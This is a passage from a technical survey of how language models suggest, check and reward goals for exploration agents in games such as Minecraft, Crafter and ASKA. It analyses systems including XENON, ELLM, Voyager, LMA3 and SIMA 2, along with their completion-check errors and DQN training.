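Even imperfect predictions greatly reduced exploration. DECKARD learned to craft a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps, compared with 32 million for a version without the language model. When Nottingham and colleagues added links to a correct graph or deleted links from it, the agent still learned faster than it did without predictions, even when the graph contained many errors.

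DECKARD corrects a recipe only after the agent has obtained the item, so a wrong prediction that prevents success can remain uncorrected. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) address this in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* with XENON, a system that also learns from failures. The goals come from a fixed list of 67 items, and the language model predicts how to obtain them.

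One study used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, and audited its initial beliefs about 75 items. The model named the right ingredients for 23% of the items and also gave the right quantities for 8%. It left out a required ingredient for 57% of the items and included an unnecessary one for 57%. Another 8% of the items did not exist, and 23% had a nonexistent item somewhere among their prerequisites. These figures are much worse than Codex's, but the models differ in size and the two studies covered different items, so the comparison doesn't show a trend over time.

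Lee and colleagues found that telling the model its plan had failed and asking for a better one did not improve overall accuracy. For example, the model predicted that a player needs iron ore and a crafting table to make an iron nugget, which is made from an iron ingot. It repeated this answer after a new prompt showed it the failed attempt, an inventory that included two iron ingots, and correct recipes for similar items. Across the 67 items, an agent that relied on such prompts learned about 40% of the requirements correctly, the same as one that never corrected its initial recipes.

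XENON therefore keeps the beliefs outside the model and changes them with fixed rules. It counts the successes and failures of three actions (mine, craft and smelt) for each item. By default, an action becomes invalid for an item when its failures exceed its successes by two, and XENON stops offering it to the model. If all three actions become invalid, XENON treats the recipe as wrong. For an item that the agent has never obtained, six failures are enough to make all three invalid.

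The system then replaces the recipe with ingredients from similarly named items that the agent has already obtained, increasing the quantities with each revision. If several revisions fail, it treats the item as possibly nonexistent and removes it from the recipes of other items. In case the item is real but hard to obtain, the agent later tries again with a large supply of every known crafting resource. Once the agent obtains an item, the system replaces the guessed recipe with what the agent actually used.

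With these rules, XENON learned the requirements of about 60% of the items in MineRL, a version of Minecraft in which a learned controller uses simulated keyboard and mouse inputs. It learned about 90% with Mineflayer, the code interface that Voyager uses. Lee and colleagues then changed some of the recipes in a text version of the game so that the model's knowledge of Minecraft would mislead it. XENON still learned 97% correctly. It learned 30% when they replaced its rules for revising recipes with prompts to the model, and 13% when it did not revise recipes at all.

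Prompting for corrections therefore helped somewhat, and it worked better in a simpler cooking game, where it succeeded in 75% of episodes, compared with 9% for an agent adapted from DECKARD and 100% for XENON. Larger models may respond better to evidence that they are wrong, but the experiments show that a small model can't be relied on to correct itself in Minecraft, even when the evidence is in the prompt.

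Failures can be hard to learn from, because an attempt can fail even when the belief behind it is correct. In MineRL, XENON learned none of the six recipes for items that use redstone, a material for circuits, because the controller couldn't gather enough resources to test them. With Mineflayer's more capable controls, it learned five.

A small wording error can make an achievable goal look infeasible, especially to a system that only counts failures. *RESKILL* (2026) describes an agent that had to craft spruce planks in TextCraft, a text game about crafting. The recipe called for "1 spruce logs", but the agent wrote "1 spruce log" and the game rejected the command. RESKILL lists possible causes of a failure, tests repairs aimed at different causes and records the results. Here it changed the agent's instructions to require copying ingredient names exactly, and the next attempt succeeded.

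Successful attempts can also reveal errors, such as overestimated requirements, which failures would never expose. In *SCALAR* (2026), a language model specifies skills and their requirements for agents in Craftax, a larger game that builds on Crafter. The model's specification listed three pieces of iron for an iron pickaxe, as in Minecraft, but Craftax requires only one. An agent following this specification can still make the pickaxe but spends extra time collecting iron. Such overestimates add up along a chain of prerequisites. In the full game, agents spent almost the entire episode on preparation, leaving practically no time to practise later skills such as killing eight orcs.

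SCALAR gives the model records of ten successful attempts so that it can revise the requirements. In the simpler version of the game, this raised the share of training time spent on collecting diamonds, the target skill, from about 50% to about 75%. The model also used the records to find prerequisites it had missed. Agents never ate a plant under the original requirements, but succeeded 92% of the time after the revision.

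## Detecting whether a goal has been reached

A programmer can write a test for "collect wood" before training starts, but not for the goals that a language model will make up along the way. Systems that use suggested goals therefore need a completion check that works for goals nobody listed in advance. The check can make two kinds of error. A false positive passes a goal that the agent did not reach, and a false negative misses one that it did. Which errors are likely depends largely on the evidence the check uses, and this differs between systems:

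| System | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ELLM | A caption of the agent's last action | A similarity score, with a minimum for any reward |
| Voyager | The agent's state after its program has run | Yes or no, with advice after a failure |
| LMA3 | The text record of a whole episode | Yes or no, with the step at which the agent reached the goal |
| SIMA 2 | A video of the attempt | A score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more is a success |

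### Comparing captions with goals in ELLM

ELLM compares two short texts: the suggested goal and the transition captioner's description of what the agent just did. SentenceBERT, a small pretrained language model, turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If c is the caption, g is the goal and E gives the vector for a text, their cosine similarity is

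Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a single goal, the reward is Δ(c, g) if this exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. When the language model has suggested k goals, Du and colleagues use the best match:

r = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ), for i = 1, …, k, if this maximum exceeds T; otherwise r = 0

Suppose the agent chops a tree while the goals are "chop tree", "chop grass" and "drink water". The table shows the similarities for two possible captions. The numbers are invented for illustration, except for the 1.00, which is exact because the two texts are identical.

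| Goal | Caption: "chop tree" | Caption: "You cut some wood from a tree" |
|---|---|---|
| chop tree | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| chop grass | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| drink water | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With the short caption and a threshold of, say, 0.9, the agent earns a reward of 1.00. With the full sentence and a threshold of 0.5, it earns 0.70. Both results are correct. If the agent has already chopped a tree in this episode, however, the once-per-episode filter has removed that goal. The short caption's best remaining match is then 0.60, below the threshold, so the agent correctly earns nothing. The full sentence's best remaining match is 0.55, above the threshold, so the agent earns a reward for cutting grass it never touched.

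In most of their Crafter experiments, Du and colleagues used the short kind of caption. Each action in the game has a fixed label, such as "eat cow", and the transition captioner outputs the label of the action the agent chose. Codex's goals mostly use the same verbs and nouns as these labels, so they often match the caption exactly. The similarity score handles goals that Codex words differently.

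An action label describes only what the agent attempted, so an agent that tries to mine stone without a pickaxe can earn the reward as long as it is facing stone. The captioner for Housekeep uses better evidence of the result, because it reads from the simulator which receptacle each visible object is in.

### Errors from a learned captioner

To test ELLM without ready-made action labels, Du and colleagues trained a transition captioner on recordings of a Crafter agent. They used 847 human-written captions and 900 synthetic ones drawn from a set of three to eight sentences for each type of event. The captioner takes the images before and after an action, along with changes in the inventory and nearby objects, and produces a sentence such as "You built a sword out of wood." Full sentences resemble short goals less closely than action labels do, so Du and colleagues lowered the threshold to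 0.5.

They then took events in which an agent had unlocked a given achievement, with 27 to 100 examples of each achievement, and measured how often the check detected that achievement and each of the others. The check missed the true achievement 11% of the time on average. It missed every example of "chop grass" because people had described the outcome of the action, collecting a sapling, and the similarity between "collect sapling" and "chop grass" was too low.

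False positives were also common, especially between achievements that share words such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". For example, a sentence about building a wooden sword has a similar vector to the goal of making a wooden pickaxe because the two texts are about similar things, but the agent has made only the sword.

Both kinds of error can affect the same goal. When an agent chopped a tree, the check was very likely to detect "chop grass" as well as "chop tree". An agent with the goal "chop grass" would earn nothing for cutting grass but would probably be rewarded for chopping a tree. Changing the threshold would not fix this. A higher threshold might stop the false reward but would still miss cutting grass, and a threshold low enough to detect cutting grass would also accept chopping a tree.

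Du and colleagues found that agents trained with this captioner did somewhat worse but still explored fairly well. They used the captioner only on actions that had succeeded, so the system still needed the simulator to tell successes from failures. The experiment therefore shows the effect of confusing one achievement with another, but not how often a learned captioner would report an achievement when nothing had happened. A robot without a simulator would be subject to both kinds of error.

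### Voyager's critic

Voyager uses a second instance of GPT-4, which Wang and colleagues call a critic, to check whether a task is complete. After a program has run, the critic receives the task, some general advice from GPT-3.5 about how to do it, and most of the state fields from the task-setting prompt. It writes out its reasoning, gives a verdict of true or false and, if the task failed, suggests what to do differently. Doing more than the task requires counts as a success.

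The critic can use knowledge of the game that a simple text comparison would not include. In one example in its prompt, the task is to mine five iron ore and the inventory contains five "raw_iron". The correct answer is success, because mining iron ore in Minecraft yields raw iron. In another, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the agent has enough planks and sticks but no pickaxe. The correct answer is failure, with advice to craft the pickaxe at a crafting table from three planks and two sticks.

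But the critic receives only the state at the end. It doesn't receive the inventory from before the attempt or a record of what happened, so it has to infer an event from what the event would have left behind. Several of the examples in the prompt teach it to do so in ways that can go wrong:

| Task | Evidence that counts as success in the prompt | How the same evidence could arise without the event |
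|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 zombie | One piece of rotten flesh in the inventory | The agent kept it from an earlier fight |
| Eat 1 item of food | Hunger bar at 20 out of 20 | The bar was already full |
| Plant 1 wheat seed | Farmland and wheat among the nearby blocks | Someone else's farm is nearby |
| Mine 3 wood logs | Four logs in the inventory | The agent had them before it started |

Wang and colleagues let the agent keep its inventory when it dies, so old items are likely to remain. They also leave nearby creatures out of the description given to the critic, because they consider this information unhelpful for assessing a task. The critic could therefore pass "Kill 1 zombie" because of old rotten flesh in the inventory, while the zombie is still attacking the agent. This risk is somewhat lower because Voyager favors new tasks, and an agent that has never met a zombie is unlikely to be carrying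 rotten flesh.

Smyth and Suglia noticed the confusion between having an item and having just obtained it in gathering tasks, so when they adapted Voyager, they changed the task-setting prompt to have the model state the total the agent should end up with. If the agent needs eleven logs and has four, the task should be to gather eleven, because the check will count the four it already has. This makes the task agree with the check, but the agent then gets credit for eleven logs after collecting seven. Comparing the inventory before and after the program runs would also address this, and would help with the rotten flesh too.

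The critic can also miss successes. Wang and colleagues mention that it sometimes failed to recognise string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. A creature in Minecraft may also drop nothing when it dies, in which case the inventory doesn't show that the agent won the fight. A meal that raises the hunger bar from 8 to 14 is also hard to classify using a rule about full bars. A single false negative does little harm in Voyager, since GPT-4 just revises a program that already worked. If the critic misses the success in all four rounds, Voyager adds the task to its list of failures as too hard.

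### What the critic contributes

When Wang and colleagues removed the critic from Voyager, the number of different items the agent found fell by 73%, a larger drop than when they removed either the game's messages or the error reports. They don't give an error rate for the critic.

This is strong evidence that Voyager needs a completion check, but little evidence of how accurate the check is. Removing the critic takes away the verdict, the advice that helps GPT-4 repair a program, and the ability to stop early. Without the critic, GPT-4 wrote and revised every program for four rounds, whether or not the first one had worked. Wang and colleagues' main comparison lasted 160 rounds, enough for only 40 tasks at four rounds each. The full system found 63 different items in that time. A critic that was wrong fairly often could still produce much of this benefit by letting the agent move on from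 easy tasks after one round.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with other agents shows that a critic is not enough by itself. They gave the same critic to an agent based on Reflexion, an earlier method in which a language model reflects on its mistakes and tries again. That agent collected only five different items in each of its three runs. It had no automatic curriculum, only the task of exploring the world and getting as many items as possible. This task has no clear end, so there was little for the critic to confirm. The critic is more useful when something else turns the general aim into tasks like "Craft 1 stone pickaxe".

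Another baseline, AutoGPT, used a much weaker check, treating a subgoal as complete whenever its program ran without an error. A program that searches for iron, finds none and stops will often meet this condition, so the check can pass an attempt that changed nothing.

### Judging whole episodes in LMA3

LMA3's judge avoids Voyager's difficulty with old evidence because it receives a record of the whole episode. Colas and colleagues give ChatGPT a list of goals along with every action and the game's response to it, and ask which goals the agent achieved and at what step. In one example from the prompt, the player roasts an onion at step 53, fries a carrot at step 54 and roasts a pepper at step 55. The answer for the goal "roast two ingredients in the oven" is "yes (step 55)", because the carrot was cooked on the stove and doesn't count.

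With the full record, the judge can assess goals that depend on order or repetition, such as Colas and colleagues' example of bringing the onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. The final state of the kitchen would look the same if the agent had never touched the dishwasher, and no description of a single action could establish the order.

The judge works with a relabeller. After each episode, ChatGPT receives the same record and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not it was trying to, and the step at which it achieved each one. If an agent sets out to make a meal but only manages to open the fridge, the system can store its actions up to that step as a successful attempt at "open the fridge". Researchers call this hindsight relabelling, and it lets an agent learn from episodes that would otherwise count as failures.

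ChatGPT might list something that never happened, so Colas and colleagues have the judge check each goal the relabeller lists. The judge also checks the goal the agent was pursuing and its subgoals. The researchers set the relabeller to vary its answers and the judge to always give its most likely answer.

The timing matters as well as the verdict, because a recording that ends too early leaves out the achievement. One worked example in the relabeller's prompt contains this error. The player picks up a potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, but the example answer gives step 84 for cutting it. A recording that ended there would teach the agent to pick up a potato when the goal was to cut one. The judge may catch some of these mistakes, because it gives its own step for each goal and its prompt has the correct step for a similar goal in the same episode.

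The relabeller also misses some goals that the agents have reached. Colas and colleagues tested LMA3 on 69 goals they had chosen themselves, such as "slice the red apple", and scored it with exact hand-written tests. The agents reached a large fraction of these goals. Colas and colleagues then searched the agents' stored action sequences with a perfect relabeller, without any further practice in the game, and the success rate rose to 98%. The agents had already reached nearly all the goals, but LMA3's own relabeller had sometimes described other parts of the episode instead.

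The relabeller's descriptions depend partly on its prompt, which instructs it to describe the most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals that the player achieved. When Colas and colleagues replaced eleven simple examples in the prompt, such as "roast a white onion", with more elaborate ones, such as "find out whether the keyholder has something on it", the agents discovered a wider variety of goals, and more of those goals combined several actions. The relabeller therefore influences which of the agent's many small achievements become goals.

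### How to read a 9% error rate

Colas and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels for 100 episodes, of which people labeled 56 as successes and 44 as failures. The judge missed 9% of the successes (about five episodes) and accepted 9% of the failures as successes (about four). With so few errors, the true rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 4% to 21%.

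A 9% false-positive rate does more harm when the agent rarely succeeds. In this sample, the judge passed about 55 episodes, of which 4 were failures, so 7% of its passes were wrong. Suppose instead that an agent attempts a hard goal 1,000 times and succeeds 50 times. At the same error rates, the judge would pass about 46 of the 50 successes and about 86 of the 950 failures, so nearly two thirds of its passes would be wrong.

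A check may be good enough for goals the agent has mostly mastered but misleading for goals at the edge of its ability, where most attempts fail. Hindsight relabelling helps because the relabeller describes what it finds in the record, so most of the goals it sends to the judge should be ones the agent achieved.

A single false positive can also recur. LMA3 stores the actions that led to a success and repeats them when the goal comes up again. Since the kitchen is the same every time, the agent will get the same result, and the judge will probably accept it again.

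### Scoring video in SIMA 2

SIMA 2 has access only to the game's images, so the SIMA Team had a Gemini model score videos of the agent's attempts. The model receives the video, the task and a rubric, and returns a score from 0 to 100. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how well it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts.

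The SIMA Team wrote the rubric by adjusting the prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. For each pair of videos, people had chosen the one in which the player did better at the task.

Preference pairs of this kind can show whether the scores rank attempts correctly, but not where the cut-off for success should be. If people prefer the first video to the second, scores of 90 and 60 agree with them, and so do scores of 45 and 30, even though the first pair would count as two successes and the second as two failures. The SIMA Team also collected yes-or-no ratings from people, which could help to place the cut-off, but they describe the rubric's calibration in terms of preference pairs. The cut-off is even less certain because one number combines completion and directness, so a low score may mean that the agent failed or that it wandered about before succeeding.

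The SIMA Team tested the agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not encountered in training. They started with a fixed set of tasks, such as picking up sticks, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. At first the agent scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, it passed all of them and scored higher on average than people with several hours' experience of the game.

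These scores came from the same judge that had supplied the training signal. A rising score could therefore mean that the agent had got better at the task or that it had learned behaviour the judge overrates. The agent had also trained on the rubric, including its preference for direct behaviour, so scoring higher than people doesn't necessarily mean that it played better.

A separate test provides better evidence. After the agent had trained on tasks set by Gemini, people told it step by step to work through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of tools and buildings that the game unlocks. It got much further than the version without this training and built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether a shelter exists, so measuring this improvement doesn't depend on the judge. The result shows that the judge's scores were accurate enough to produce useful learning, but we can't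 tell from it how many attempts were scored incorrectly.

Some environments have no internal state to consult. The SIMA Team also trained the agent in worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive video from a text description or an image. Such a world contains no stored object called "red mushroom" whose position a program could look up, so a person or a model has to look at the video to decide whether the agent found the mushroom. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in new kinds of scenery.

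### When the same model sets, attempts and judges the task

In LMA3, ChatGPT both sets goals and judges the results, as GPT-4 does in Voyager. SIMA 2's task setter, judge and agent are all Gemini models. A judge is less useful as a check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the task setter or the agent.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the relabeller's descriptions are false and the judge passes 9% of goals that the agent did not reach. If the two models' errors are unrelated, 0.20 × 0.09 = 1.8% of all descriptions would be false and still pass. If the judge repeats the relabeller's misreading half the time, the figure would be 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%. Colas and colleagues' measured rate of 9% doesn't show which case is more realistic, because it doesn't separate the relabeller's mistakes from other goals that the agent failed to reach.

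Even different models can make related errors when they share information. Voyager gives GPT-3.5's advice about a task to both the GPT-4 instance that writes the program and the critic. If the advice is wrong about what the task involves, the program may do the wrong thing and the critic may approve it.

Shared mistakes matter more when the evidence is easy to misread. The mistake that led GPT-4 to ask for a nonexistent copper sword could in principle have misled the critic too, but to pass the task the critic would have had to ignore the inventory, a list the game produces, which would never include a copper sword. Video is easier to misread. If a Gemini model mistook one kind of hut in ASKA for another, it might set the task of going to the workshop, send the agent to the wrong building and then score the visit as a success, and nothing in the loop would correct the mistake.

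Smyth and Suglia measured the errors of a newer judge in VoyagerVision, their version of Voyager with screenshots. In the test where they chose the structures themselves, GPT-4o both wrote the building programs and judged the results. There were ten attempts at each structure, and the researchers checked every final verdict by hand:

| Structure | Successes according to GPT-4o | Successes on manual review |
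|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 | 7 |
| Wall | 2 | 2 |
| Stairs | 6 | 6 |
| Portal | 1 | 1 |
| Pyramid | 4 | 2 |
| Total (of 50) | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4o passed 2 of the 32 failed builds, or about 6%, so the model can judge its own work reasonably well when the tasks are simple. Both were among the 8 failed pyramids. The pyramid has three square layers, six, four and two blocks wide, and a single screenshot can't show all its sides. A wall or a pole is much easier to see from one position. With only ten attempts at each structure, the result is suggestive at best. Smyth and Suglia didn't try another judge on the same screenshots, so it also doesn't show whether a different model would have made fewer mistakes.

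### How the check restricts the goals

A goal is of little use to these systems if they can't detect when the agent has reached it. This is why Voyager bans placing, building, planting and trading tasks.

The ban excludes some tasks that the critic could check from text. Trading changes the inventory, so the critic could confirm many trades the same way it confirms crafting. The critic's prompt includes a worked example for planting wheat and a note that the list of nearby blocks is useful for some placing and planting tasks. Building is harder to check because the list can show that there are oak planks nearby but not that they form a house.

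In VoyagerVision, Smyth and Suglia told the critic to rely mainly on the screenshot for building tasks. Without the ban, the agent could propose, attempt and check structures itself, though most of the structures it completed were about as simple as the poles and walls in the table. They tested building and gathering, so their results don't show whether a screenshot would help with planting or trading.

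When a screenshot is used as evidence, the agent also has to get a good view of its own work, and a correct structure can fail because the agent is facing the wrong way. Smyth and Suglia prompt GPT-4o to move the agent at least four blocks away from a finished structure, raise it two blocks off the ground on a pillar of dirt, and have it look at what it has built. The prompt also says to move the agent if something blocks the view, but GPT-4o's programs often didn't do this. In one of the critic's examples, no pole is visible, so the task counts as a failure, with the explanation that the agent either did not build a pole or is not looking at it.

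The critic also checks the structure only after the program has finished. Smyth and Suglia suggest taking screenshots during construction, so that GPT-4o could correct a crooked first layer before building on top of it. A series of images could also help check goals that depend on what happened along the way.

Colas and colleagues point out that ELLM can reward the agent only for behaviour that the captioner can describe, and that building a captioner requires some idea of what the agent might do. Each caption also covers a single action. If Codex suggested "chop four trees", the check would not combine four "chop tree" captions to match the whole goal. The first caption might be similar enough to count as a match, and the agent would then earn the reward after one tree.

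LMA3 can check almost any goal that someone can express as a sentence about the episode, and its agents recorded about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes. Some of these goals are hard to judge because they are vague. For "waste food", the judge has to decide whether slicing an apple and leaving it on a chair counts, and two people might well disagree. "Tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" is easier to judge because it names a specific act that the judge can confirm from the record.

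To evaluate their agents on some tasks, the SIMA Team wrote programs that look for text on the screen, such as a message that appears when the player picks something up. These tests are easy to repeat but work only for outcomes that produce recognisable text. The team made some of them stricter by requiring the text to stay on the screen for several seconds, so that an agent could not pass by briefly opening the right menu on its way to something else. For tasks without such text, they relied on human raters, who did not always agree, so they collected five ratings for each video.

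These limits favour activities such as crafting an iron pickaxe, which adds an item to the agent's inventory and which any of the checks could confirm with the right description. Building a house that its owner likes is harder to verify, because neither the inventory nor a good picture of the house shows whether the owner likes it. When designers keep only the goals that their system can verify, agents will practise collecting and crafting more than people's interests would suggest, whatever goals the language model might otherwise have proposed.

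## Training a policy on suggested goals

ELLM's completion check produces a reward at every step of the game, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent on these rewards. The policy network starts with random weights, so at first the agent reaches suggested goals only by accident. How often the same goal can earn a reward strongly affects what the agent learns from these accidents.

### ELLM's training loop

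At each step of exploration pretraining, ELLM gets a list of goals for the current scene and applies the once-per-episode filter. The policy then chooses an action, and the closest match among the remaining goals determines the reward. ELLM stores the observation, action, remaining goals, reward and next observation in a buffer. Every fourth step, the learning algorithm draws a batch of stored steps (64 in Crafter) and updates the network with them. Because the buffer includes the reward, the agent can learn from the same step many times without querying the language model again.

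Du and colleagues use DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that became known for learning Atari games from pixels. For each available action, the network estimates the discounted sum of rewards that the agent will collect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Training moves the estimate for a stored step t towards a target:

y = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³Q⁻(sₜ₊₃, a*)

Here s is the network's input, Q⁻ is the estimate from an older copy of the network, and a* is the action that the current network rates highest at step t+3. Suppose the agent takes two steps to a lake and then drinks, earning rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the older copy estimates that the agent will earn 2 more after that. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.98 + 0.97 × 2 = 2.92. If the network's estimate for the first step towards the lake was 2, the update raises it, and the agent becomes more likely to walk to the lake.

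The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a small probability ε, it takes a random action instead, which lets it learn about actions it would otherwise never try. In Crafter, ε falls to 1% over the course of training.

### Policies with and without the goals as input

Du and colleagues trained two versions of the agent. Both receive the last four images of the game and the vector for the current caption. The goal-conditioned version also receives a single vector that SentenceBERT produces from the remaining goals, joined into one text. The goal-free version is rewarded in the same way but has to learn from experience what earns rewards.

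Du and colleagues found no significant advantage for goal conditioning during pretraining, even though the filter makes rewards depend on the past. Attacking a cow earns a reward the first time and nothing the second time, and the images and caption may look the same in both cases. Only the goal-conditioned agent receives the list of goals, which no longer includes "attack cow" the second time. Du and colleagues suggest that the goal-free agent can infer the goals from the scene, since a tree in view usually means that chopping it is one of them. The goal-conditioned agent also has to learn what the goal texts mean, which takes time. Its advantage appeared later, when the researchers gave the agents specific tasks.

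### An episode with and without the filter

Suppose the agent is facing a tree, with water three steps away and a cow two steps beyond the water. At every step, the language model suggests "chop tree", "drink water" and "attack cow", and each exact match earns a reward of 1. Chopping a tree in Crafter leaves the tree standing, so the agent can chop it again. The table compares two ways of spending eight steps:

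| Behaviour | Reward without the filter | Reward with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chop the same tree eight times | 8 | 1 |
| Chop the tree, walk three steps, drink, walk two steps, attack the cow | 3 | 3 |

Without the filter, an agent that keeps chopping the tree earns 1 per step, the maximum ELLM's reward allows. Each step spent walking loses reward that no later discovery can make up, so it is optimal to keep chopping. With the filter, a second chop earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to leave the tree.

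Du and colleagues confirmed this by training agents without the filter in Crafter and Housekeep. The agents learned to repeat a small set of easy goals and did not explore widely. Mantiuk and Grotehans reimplemented ELLM with the open model Mistral 7B and made the filter optional, so others can run the same comparison.

The filter resets at the start of each episode, so the agent can earn a reward for chopping a tree again and keeps practicing the skill. Within an episode, it gets the most reward by chopping one tree quickly and moving on to other goals. But the filter also discourages useful repetition, such as gathering wood for several tools.

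Another solution is to end the episode as soon as the agent succeeds. Pappalardo and colleagues do this in Craftax, where they train a single policy on many goals. Each episode has one goal, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching it and nothing otherwise. Ending the episode prevents the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but it also means the agent can't go on to a second goal in the same episode, as an ELLM agent can.

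### Exploration in Crafter

To test exploration, Du and colleagues trained agents in their modified Crafter, which has 260 actions, a stronger player and a crafting table that takes fewer resources to build. They counted how many of the game's 22 achievements an agent unlocked per episode, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. No agent received the game's own reward, though one comparison agent, the oracle, had access to the correct goals.

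| Method | What earns a reward | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Any sensible goal that is possible in the current scene, once per episode | About 9 |
| ELLM | Any goal the language model suggests, once per episode | About 6 |
| Novelty | Any action in front of the right object, including "drink tree", once per episode | Under 3 |
| APT | Reaching states unlike those in memory | Under 3 |
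| RND | Reaching states where a network's predictions are poor | Under 3 |

Novelty and the oracle both use a once-per-episode rule and exact, hand-written rewards, but Novelty also rewards nonsensical goals. With 260 actions, there are so many of these goals that the agent spends most of its effort on them. The once-per-episode rule is therefore not enough by itself, and knowing which goals are sensible adds at least six achievements per episode in this version of the game. ELLM gets about half of that benefit from a language model, without a hand-written list of sensible goals.

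Even the oracle unlocked fewer than half of the achievements, so better suggestions alone would not have solved the game. The agent still had to learn long sequences of actions from rewards it rarely reached.

The size of ELLM's advantage may depend on the modified actions, since an agent needs less common sense with the original "do" command. Du and colleagues did test their other two changes. When they restored the original attack strength and the original material requirements for the table, the results changed little and the methods kept the same ranking, though this test used only three seeds.

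Methods that explore without a language model have also improved. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) introduces C-TeC, which computes a reward from learned representations of how states follow one another in time. In Craftax-Classic, with no task reward, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than RND and two other established exploration methods. The paper doesn't compare C-TeC with ELLM, so we don't know whether suggested goals would still have an advantage over C-TeC.

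When Du and colleagues repeated pretraining with the learned captioner, using three seeds, ELLM's performance fell more than the other methods' did. The captioner's false positives may have done limited damage because it described only successful actions. If the agent chopped a tree and earned the reward for "chop grass", it had still done something useful. The wrong label could matter much more to a goal-conditioned policy, which might learn that "chop grass" means chopping trees, than to a goal-free policy, which learns only that chopping the tree earned a reward.

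### Transfer to seven tasks

To find out how well exploration pretraining prepares an agent for later tasks, Du and colleagues chose seven tasks in Crafter:

| Task | What the agent must do | Likely experience from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Place crafting table | Chop a tree, then place a table | Most agents have done it |
| Attack cow | Chase and attack a cow | Most agents have done it |
| Make wood sword | Chop a tree, place a table, chop another tree, make the sword | Many agents have rarely or never done it |
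| Mine stone | Do the same but make a wooden pickaxe, then find and mine stone | Codex never suggested the pickaxe |
| Deforestation | Chop four trees in a row | The filter discourages it |
| Gardening | Collect water, then chop grass | Agents may know both steps but not the sequence |
| Plant row | Plant two plants in a row | The captions cannot describe a row |

Fine-tuning, which continues training the same network with the new task's reward, worked poorly in Crafter for every method, even the oracle. Early in fine-tuning, agents often unlearned all their useful behaviour, including moving around to interact with objects.

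Du and colleagues think the cause is a change in how often rewards arrive and how large they are. Suppose an agent has learned during pretraining that walking towards a tree leads to rewards worth about 4. Its new task is to make a sword, and it earns nothing until the sword is finished. The agent walks to the tree, chops it and receives 0, so DQN lowers its estimate for walking to trees. The same happens to its other habits, so the agent stops doing the things that lead to a sword before it can make one.

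Lowering the learning rate, freezing the network's early layers, rescaling the new rewards and starting with less random exploration helped somewhat. However, the resulting agents still learned more slowly or performed worse in the end than agents trained from scratch.

Du and colleagues therefore kept the old policy unchanged and used it to help a new agent explore. The new agent starts with a fresh network and learns only from the task's reward. Half of its exploratory actions are random, and the other half come from the old policy. At ε = 0.2, for example, the new agent follows its own estimates 80% of the time, acts randomly 10% of the time and follows the old policy 10% of the time. This avoids the problem with fine-tuning because the new network never inherits the old reward estimates. The old policy only makes the agent more likely to come across a tree or a cow and try the appropriate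 action.

With this method, ELLM was the only approach that had some success on all seven tasks, and its goal-conditioned version performed best on average. But Du and colleagues gave that version the sequence of subgoals for each task, such as the steps leading to a sword, which the RND and APT agents could not use. The goal-free version allows a fairer comparison of what the agents learned in pretraining, and it also had some success on every task.

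Results varied widely between tasks and between seeds. ELLM agents usually learned to place tables and attack cows during pretraining, so all five runs improved at a similar rate on those tasks. They usually did not learn to make wood swords, so progress on that task depended on when each agent happened to make its first one. With five seeds, one lucky run can noticeably raise the average. No pretrained agent succeeded at mining stone with a reward only at the end, so Du and colleagues had to reward each intermediate step. Success on that task therefore depended partly on a hand-written list of steps, which suggested goals are supposed to replace.

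### Housekeep and the accuracy of suggestions

In Housekeep, Du and colleagues could compare the language model's suggestions with placements that people had chosen. They trained agents for 4 million steps on the suggested goals and then for 1 million steps on the correct placements, again with five seeds. During pretraining, ELLM had higher success rates than the other methods in three of the four tasks. One of these methods rewarded any new instance of picking up or placing an object, so rewarding the right kinds of action does not fully explain ELLM's advantage over it.

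Success during pretraining was much higher in the first two tasks, where the language model recognised more of the correct placements:

| Task | Correct placements accepted | Incorrect placements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 87.6% |

Du and colleagues attribute the difference in success to the model's accuracy. This makes sense, because if the model rejects a correct placement, ELLM never rewards the robot for it. In task 3, the model rejected half of the correct placements. But four tasks are too few to establish the relationship, and the tasks also differed in their rooms and objects. Each task had only a few correct placements, so a single error could change the accuracy by many percentage points.

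Fine-tuning worked much better here than in Crafter. The robot's old and new rewards were similar, since both were for putting objects in particular places, and its performance dipped only slightly when the reward changed. The goal-conditioned version's performance dropped more. Du and colleagues think this is because it receives all its goals as one text, so changing a single goal changes the whole vector that encodes the text, and the agent has to learn what the new vector means.

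ELLM also matched or outperformed the other methods when its pretrained policy guided a new agent. RND and APT did comparatively better with this approach than with fine-tuning. Their pretraining had little to do with tidying, so their reward estimates were a poor starting point. But their behaviour could still help a new agent find objects and receptacles.

### Goals in imagined experience

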